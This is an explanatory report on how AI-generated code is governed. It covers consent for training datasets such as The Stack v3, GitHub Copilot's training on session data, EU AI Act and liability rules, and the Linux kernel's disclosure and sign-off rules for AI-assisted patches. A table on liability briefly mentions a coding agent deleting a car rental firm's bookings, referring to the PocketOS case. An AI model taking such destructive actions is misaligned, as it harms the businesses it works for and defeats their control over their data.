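Software Heritage lost its leverage with The Stack v3 because Hugging Face downloaded the code directly from GitHub and put the files in the dataset, so nobody needs the archive's agreement. On the training set's page, Hugging Face requires users to credit the dataset and follow the original licenses, but it does not require them to release their models, so a company can train a closed model on v3.

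### Asking first

Many critics think the project should include code only if its author has agreed. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Opt-out form*, a defender called The Stack a "practical middle ground", large enough to train good models and more open than secretly collecting everything. A critic replied that this was a false choice because BigCode could have asked for permission.

Asking code owners for permission would leave much less data. Most people ignore such requests, whether silence counts as consent or refusal. If the owners of 1% of the code in v3 agreed, the training set would shrink from 4.9 trillion tokens to 49 billion, about a quarter of the v1 training set. The 1% is a guess, but the share would have to be far higher to train a competitive general model.

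Kocetkov and colleagues showed that a developer can give up a lot of training data with a moderate loss in performance. After they removed near-duplicates, their small model solved 44.0% of the problems when trained on code with any license or none, and 37.0% when trained only on permissively licensed code. The lower score still matched that of an OpenAI Codex model of similar size. Larger models need more data, so the loss could be greater today.

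These results support treating the two groups of authors differently. An opt-out is defensible for someone who chose the MIT license, and so at least invited reuse, if the project also deals with credit. Hugging Face should ask before using code whose author chose no license, because that author hasn't invited reuse. The first version of The Stack came close to this rule.

A strict consent rule for public code would also favor companies with other sources of training data. A large software company can train on its own code, and the maker of a popular coding tool can train on what its users type.

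### Training on Copilot sessions

Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has used data from Copilot sessions to train its models unless the user opts out. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* lists prompts, outputs, code snippets, file names, repository structures and feedback as training data. GitHub may share the data with Microsoft, but not with outside model providers. GitHub's product chief, Mario Rodriguez, said that training on data from Microsoft employees had led users to accept more suggestions.

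| Copilot plan | Used for training by default? |
|---|---|
| Free, Pro and Pro+ | Yes |
| Free Pro plan for students and teachers | No |
| Business and Enterprise | No |

heise online's *Only with opt-out* reports the exemption for students and teachers. People who had already opted out of GitHub collecting this data for product improvement keep that setting.

GitHub promises in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) not to train on the stored contents of private repositories, but the session data it trains on can come from work in those repositories. Suppose a developer at the web shop uses a personal Pro plan to fix the login page. GitHub may train on the snippets that Copilot handled, even though the shop never published its code or agreed to the terms.

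As with The Stack, the person who can opt out of training is not always the person with the most at stake. An employer can address this by controlling which plans its staff use. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars the use of personal plans for the university's code unless the user has turned training off and obtained written approval.

### What EU law requires

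BigCode's rules are voluntary, but Article 53 of the EU AI Act places two related duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect rights that owners have reserved. They must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. Makers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's other duties, but not from these.

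| Date | Step in the Act's timetable |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin for new models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |

The copyright duty is also an opt-out system. A 2019 EU directive lets companies copy works for analysis if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not reserved that right. For online content, the directive names machine-readable notices as a suitable way to reserve it. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages, found a header meant for this purpose in 115 of the 19.7 million records it checked from a 2023 crawl. That count understates how many owners objected, because they can also use other signals, such as a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers which pages to avoid.

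Developers on GitHub have less control over opting out than website owners, because GitHub controls the headers and the robots.txt file for the whole site. One critic in the Hugging Face discussion wanted an equivalent of robots.txt for code repositories. If GitHub added such a setting and the main AI developers respected it, an author could opt out once instead of filing a request with every dataset.

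The duty to publish a summary could help authors find out who has used their code. Under the Commission's template, companies name the large public datasets they used, list the web domains from which they collected the most content, and state whether they trained on data from users of their own services. If a summary names The Stack v3, an author can check the search tool. But if a company collected the code itself, its summary may list only github.com, and the author cannot tell whether the model was trained on a particular repository.

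## The Linux kernel's rules and who answers for AI-written code

Open-source developers have little control over who trains AI on their code, but they can decide which AI-generated code to accept. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and Android phones, accepts AI-written code if a person takes full responsibility for it. In October 2026 the kernel's maintainers, who decide what goes into it, agreed to drop the label that marked AI-assisted changes but kept the rule about responsibility.

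### What contributors have to disclose

Kernel developers send their changes, called patches, to public mailing lists. A cover letter introduces a series of patches, and each patch has a changelog, a description that stays in the project's history. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, asks contributors to explain in these texts which tools they used, which parts the tools affected and how they tested the result. If a few short prompts produced most of the code, contributors should include the prompts.

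The duty begins when a tool created "a meaningful amount of content". The guidelines give examples on both sides of the line.

| Use of a tool | Disclose it? |
|---|---|
| Correcting spelling, completing a name, renaming a variable | No |
| A chatbot writes a new function | Yes |
| An agent writes a file and a person cleans it up | Yes |
| A model writes or translates the changelog | Yes |
| A tool finds the bug that a person then fixes | Yes |

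Contributors must also understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. A maintainer may treat an AI-generated patch like any other, ask for extra tests, put it at the back of the queue or reject it outright.

A second document, *AI Coding Assistants* in the Linux kernel documentation, makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code and checking its license. It also requires an assistant that finds a bug to try to demonstrate it, write a fix and state plainly what it could not test, and it forbids the assistant from sending anything itself.

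Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) explains that the proposal to drop the label left the guidelines on generated content unchanged. Slashdot's headline, *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), therefore overstates the change.

### Why the kernel dropped its label

The label was a changelog line beginning with "Assisted-by". In Linux 7.0 it had to name the AI tool and the model version, according to the original Linux kernel documentation. A patch to the submission guide, *[PATCH] docs*, warned that leaving the line out "may impede the acceptance of your work".

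In July 2026 the developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening the label to "Assisted-by: LLM", because naming models gave their makers free advertising. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* passed the proposal on and noted that at least one maintainer was already deleting the labels. The kernel documentation had the short form by September. On 8 October the maintainers agreed at their annual summit to abandon the label. Sasha Levin then posted a patch to remove it, and by early November the published rules no longer required it.

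Few people had complied. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that the news site LWN found the label on 1,884 of the 18,533 changes (about 10%) in the Linux 7.3 development cycle. At the summit, the graphics maintainer Dave Airlie guessed that 90% of contributors used language models.

Suppose that 90% of the changes also involved AI. That would be about 16,680 changes, of which 14,796 had no label. Since 16,649 changes had no label in total, the chance that an unlabelled change involved AI would be

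14,796 / 16,649 ≈ 89%.

A reviewer would have learned almost nothing from a missing label, because the chance that AI was used was already 90%. Airlie's guess was about people, not changes, so the true share of changes made with AI may be much lower. If it were 30%, the chance that an unlabelled change used AI would be about 22%. A missing label would still be a poor reason to assume that a person wrote the code.

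Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads it, had predicted part of this in a January 2026 e-mail, arguing that people who send careless AI patches would never label them. Honest contributors also had a reason to stop labeling theirs. In a July exchange on the kernel mailing list, one developer wrote that nobody can prove a patch came from a model, so the rule penalizes those who admit it. Another replied that hiding AI use is also risky, because kernel development depends on trust and maintainers will examine a deceptive contributor's work more strictly. That risk deters regular contributors, but hardly anyone who plans to send only one patch.

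The label also gave little information about how much a model had done. David Hildenbrand (2026, in *Re*) suggested adding a note such as "translate commit message", "generate some test cases" or "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Contributors are least likely to write the last of these, although reviewers need it most. Brauner preferred to let each part of the kernel set its own rule.

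Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, at first opposed removing the label because it was already useful for many patches in his areas, but he later supported the removal. Other maintainers in the discussion wrote that they used the information to decide how to review a patch and how urgently, but that a readable sentence in the submission would be enough. That sentence can go in a cover letter, where the submitter can explain more than in a label.

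A label in the changelog is better for research, because anyone can search the project's history for it years later. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that it will be hard to tell whether AI-written code caused a future rise in defects. The objection is fair, but compliance is so low that the labels would have given a misleading answer anyway.

LPAR also argues that hiding which parts are AI-written makes the kernel's license unenforceable, since US copyright protects only what people write. That overstates the damage, because decades of human-written code keep their copyright with or without the label. The label also marked whole changes, so it didn't show which lines a model wrote.

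### What a signature certifies

Every kernel patch needs a line that begins with "Signed-off-by", followed by the contributor's name and e-mail address. With it the contributor agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that the kernel adopted in 2004, after the software company SCO had claimed that Linux contained its code. The signer certifies that one of these is true:

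- They wrote the contribution, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's license.
- It builds on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable license.
- Somebody who certified one of these things gave it to them, and they have not changed it.

The signer also agrees that the project may keep a public record of the contribution. Maintainers who pass the patch on add their own signatures, so the record shows the path it took to the kernel.

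The kernel's rules forbid AI agents from adding the Signed-off-by line because only a person can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). A model cannot own code, enter into an agreement or pay damages. If an agent signed, a company with a complaint would have nobody to question, and the project would have no evidence that anyone had considered the license.

But the signature only records what the contributor believes, and that belief can be wrong. Suppose an agent writes a driver, and forty of its lines match a manufacturer's secret code that somebody once leaked to GitHub. The contributor has never seen that code and signs in good faith, but the manufacturer still owns those lines. Under US copyright law, copying can be an infringement even if the person doesn't know about it, though innocence may reduce the damages.

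The maintainers' signatures add little protection here, because each maintainer relies on the previous signature. All five signatures on a patch may depend on the first contributor's guess about what a model learned in training. The signature still provides a person to ask and an exact record of what to remove.

### Projects that chose differently

Several projects decided that contributors could not honestly make such a promise about generated code.

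| Project | Date | Rule adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Gentoo, a version of Linux | April 2024 | No content made with the help of AI language tools |
| NetBSD, an operating system | May 2024 | Generated code counts as "tainted" and needs written approval from the project's leaders |
| QEMU, which simulates computers | June 2025 | No contributions believed to contain or derive from AI-generated content |
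| LLVM, a set of compiler tools | January 2026 | AI allowed, but a person must read and review everything first |
| tldraw, a drawing library | January 2026 | Automatic closing of changes from outsiders |

QEMU and the kernel use the same certificate but drew opposite conclusions from it. QEMU's policy stated that contributors must understand the copyright status of their code, and that the status of model output is too unsettled for them to do so. The kernel leaves that judgment to the person who signs. QEMU's reading is more faithful to the certificate's purpose, since a signer who can't know where the code came from adds little assurance. The kernel's reading is easier to apply, and models rarely copy more than a few lines verbatim in ordinary use.

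Gentoo's council also cited concerns about quality and ethics, such as AI's energy use. A clearer license for model output would not resolve these concerns.

Bans depend on honesty as much as labels do, because a careless developer can deny using AI. They also keep away careful developers who would admit to it. But a ban does save reviewers from arguing over each patch, because they can reject obvious cases by pointing to the rule. NetBSD's approval procedure may still allow a contributor to submit generated code if its source is known.

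A strict ban also needs a definition of AI. In LWN's *Quote of the week* (2026), the kernel developer Ted Ts'o notes that maintainers of long-term kernel versions have used neural networks since 2018 to find fixes worth copying into older releases. A ban on all code that AI tools had any part in would force people to use a very old kernel. This is a good argument against careless wording, but not against a ban on generated code, because the networks selected patches rather than writing them.

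Torvalds rejects restrictions on tools altogether. In a July message that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that critics could copy the code and start their own version of Linux, "Or just walk away". In October he sarcastically suggested forbidding compilers as well, so that developers would have to prove they understood their programs. The comparison is imperfect because a compiler uses fixed rules to translate a program the developer has written, whereas a model may choose the method and include mistakes the developer never thought about. His requirement that contributors understand their code therefore has to extend to the model's choices and mistakes.

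LLVM has a detailed rule setting out the requirement. Contributors can use any tool, but they must be able to answer questions about their work, and they should label substantial generated content. Agents may not post to the project without a person's approval. LLVM also bars the use of AI on its "good first issues", the easy tasks reserved for beginners.

That last restriction protects learning. A beginner's task, which an agent could finish in minutes, exists so that the beginner can get to know the project and perhaps stay. In a July message about newcomers, a kernel reviewer describes making time for first-time contributors but not for patches that "reek" of AI. The kernel's mentoring program follows the same policy. Because the reviewer is judging by appearance, an honest beginner with an unusually polished first patch may lose a mentor.

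Reviewers' time is the most urgent reason for limits. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that a reviewer stepped down, blaming the time lost to poor AI patches. Closing a project to outsiders, as tldraw did, removes that burden at once, but it also shuts out people who would have written a good patch by hand. In 2026, Ghostty, a terminal program, tried a milder limit, requiring an existing member to vouch for a newcomer. Newcomers without contacts may find that almost as hard to get past as a closed project.

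### Whether the policies change behavior

Most large projects have no written policy on AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions, 51% required disclosure and 74% required a person's involvement. At most about 26 of the 1,000 projects therefore had a written ban.

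These numbers contradict the claim in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) that most open-source projects have banned or heavily limited such contributions. Projects can reject AI patches without a written rule, but the kernel's permissive policy is less unusual than the article suggests. A later analysis of 281 policies also found that most allow some AI use, often with conditions.

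According to Rahman and colleagues, a study by Chen and others found that projects with explicit policies had more disclosure of AI use, richer review discussions, and differences in code quality. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the policies caused the change, because projects that write a policy probably already have active reviewers and many AI contributions. More disclosure can also mean that contributors became more honest or that more of them used AI.

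A high-profile written rule can achieve little when maintainers rarely ask about it. The Linux kernel's labelling rate was 10% under such a rule, which many contributors had never read and some maintainers undermined.

Stricter treatment may also drive away some occasional contributors. A study of 294 repositories by Afroz and others estimated that one-time contributors' merge rate was 18.18% lower than it would have been without AI-generated contributions. This could be because patches got worse or because reviewers became suspicious of strangers. The remedies would differ, because only suspicion is unfair to people who did careful work.

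Rahman and colleagues found in their survey that AI authorship alone was not a reason to reject a change. Respondents wanted a limited change, a reason for it, evidence that it works, answers to their questions and someone to maintain the code after it was merged. Contributors can provide all of these without labelling their use of AI, though a model can now also write a convincing reason and answer questions.

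### Product liability from 9 December 2026

Liability law, not the signature on a kernel patch, decides who pays when software injures someone. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. It replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly classes software as a product, whether it comes in a device, as a download or through the cloud.

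Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove fault, such as a programmer's carelessness. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise after sale from its updates or from its failure to supply security updates.

Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. They can't claim for property or data used professionally.

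| Event | Could the directive apply? |
|---|---|
| The web shop's login bug stops a customer from ordering | No, a missed purchase is not covered damage |
| A photo app's faulty update destroys a family's pictures | Yes |
| A coding agent deletes a car rental firm's bookings | No, the firm used the data professionally |
| Faulty software in a heater starts a fire in a home | Yes |

The firms in the PocketOS case would have to rely on contracts or other national law. Most faulty code causes commercial problems like theirs, so the directive covers only a small part of what can go wrong with generated software.

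Sellers are not exempt from liability because an AI wrote the code. If an agent wrote the heater's software, the heater's manufacturer is liable just as it would be for an employee's work. The manufacturer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but that defense depends on the state of scientific and technical knowledge, not on what its staff had time to read. Member states can also limit this defense.

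AI may matter more when a case reaches court. A judge can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. The judge can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A company whose engineers never understood the code will find it harder to rebut these presumptions, so it has a financial reason to keep specifications, test results and records of review.

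It is less clear whether the company that made the code generator is also liable. The generator is software, so it can be a product. But the heater contains the generator's output, not the generator, and the directive's recitals treat mere source code as information, not a product. The heater's manufacturer would probably have to rely on its contract with the AI company to recover its costs, if the contract allows it.

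Free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity is exempt. If a volunteer's library causes the heater fire, the heater's manufacturer is liable instead of the volunteer. This is sensible because the manufacturer earns money from the library and can test it in the heater.

### Security duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The directive mostly applies after harm occurs, while the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to prevent some of that harm. The Act covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. It mostly excludes ordinary websites, so it would not cover the web shop's login page, but it might cover a phone app that the shop published.

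| Date | Step in the Act's adopted timetable |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The main duties begin |

A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller report. From December 2027 it must also assess security risks before selling a product, deliver it without known exploitable flaws, list its software components and repair flaws during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Fines for breaching the central duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

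Like the directive, the Act makes no exception for generated code. It requires care in choosing outside components, including open-source ones. A router maker that uses Linux would have to consider how the kernel handles security flaws, but the Act does not require the maker to find out which lines a model wrote. That is reasonable, because a flaw is equally dangerous whether a person or a model introduced it.

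The Act places no duties on individuals who contribute code to open-source products they are not responsible for. Foundations and similar organizations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use are "stewards", with lighter duties. They must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they cannot be given administrative fines.

The kernel's rules and EU law assign responsibility to different people. The contributor who signs a patch takes "full responsibility" for it within the project, which mostly means answering questions, fixing bugs and risking their reputation. The router maker takes the legal risk, even if nobody there has spoken to the contributor.

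### When the signer cannot read everything

Torvalds tested his own rule in October. He posted ten patches to relieve a bottleneck that occurs when many processors read the same file. According to Slashdot, Anthropic's Claude Code worked under his direction to write the implementation and tests and review the code, while Torvalds ran the benchmarks. Reviewers found a race condition, a bug that depends on the order in which parallel operations happen. Torvalds then handed the work to Kiryl Shutsemau, a developer who had worked on the same bottleneck before.

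Torvalds knows the kernel better than almost anyone and publicly put his name to the patches, but he still missed the bug. Experts also write race conditions by hand, so the case doesn't show that AI made the code worse. But code needs independent review even when someone takes responsibility for it. Having someone responsible did help afterward, because the reviewers knew whom to tell and somebody who understood the problem took over.

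Nobody can read the whole kernel as it changes. The 18,533 changes for Linux 7.3 arrived over about nine weeks, or nearly 300 a day. The project therefore divides the work among maintainers who each know one part and can refuse a patch. Although AI models cannot sign off on a patch, Posch reports that several leading models now check each one, partly to weed out one another's false findings.

Holding a person responsible can improve oversight by giving them a reason to read more carefully and to submit less. But even a heavier penalty can't give them more time to read. At roughly 12 minutes for a typical AI-written change at Google, two hours of reading would cover ten changes. With those two hours, a developer whose agents produce thirty changes a day must leave twenty unsigned or sign them without reading them.

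It can change which of those two the developer chooses, but only if the developer can actually refuse. A kernel contributor can wait until next week, and a maintainer can reject a patch series without detailed review if its author cannot defend it. An employee with a public target for merged changes may have no such freedom. The employee's signature then serves mainly to identify whom the company should blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title phrase for people who take the blame for an automated system over which they had little control.

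Holding the company liable is more promising in that situation, because the company sets the targets, decides how many reviewers to hire and can slow its agents down. The EU's rules give companies an incentive to prevent failures that involve injuries, private data or security flaws. For the login bug and most other everyday failures, the incentive has to come from customers, contracts or the company's own rules, such as a limit on how many changes one person may approve in a day.
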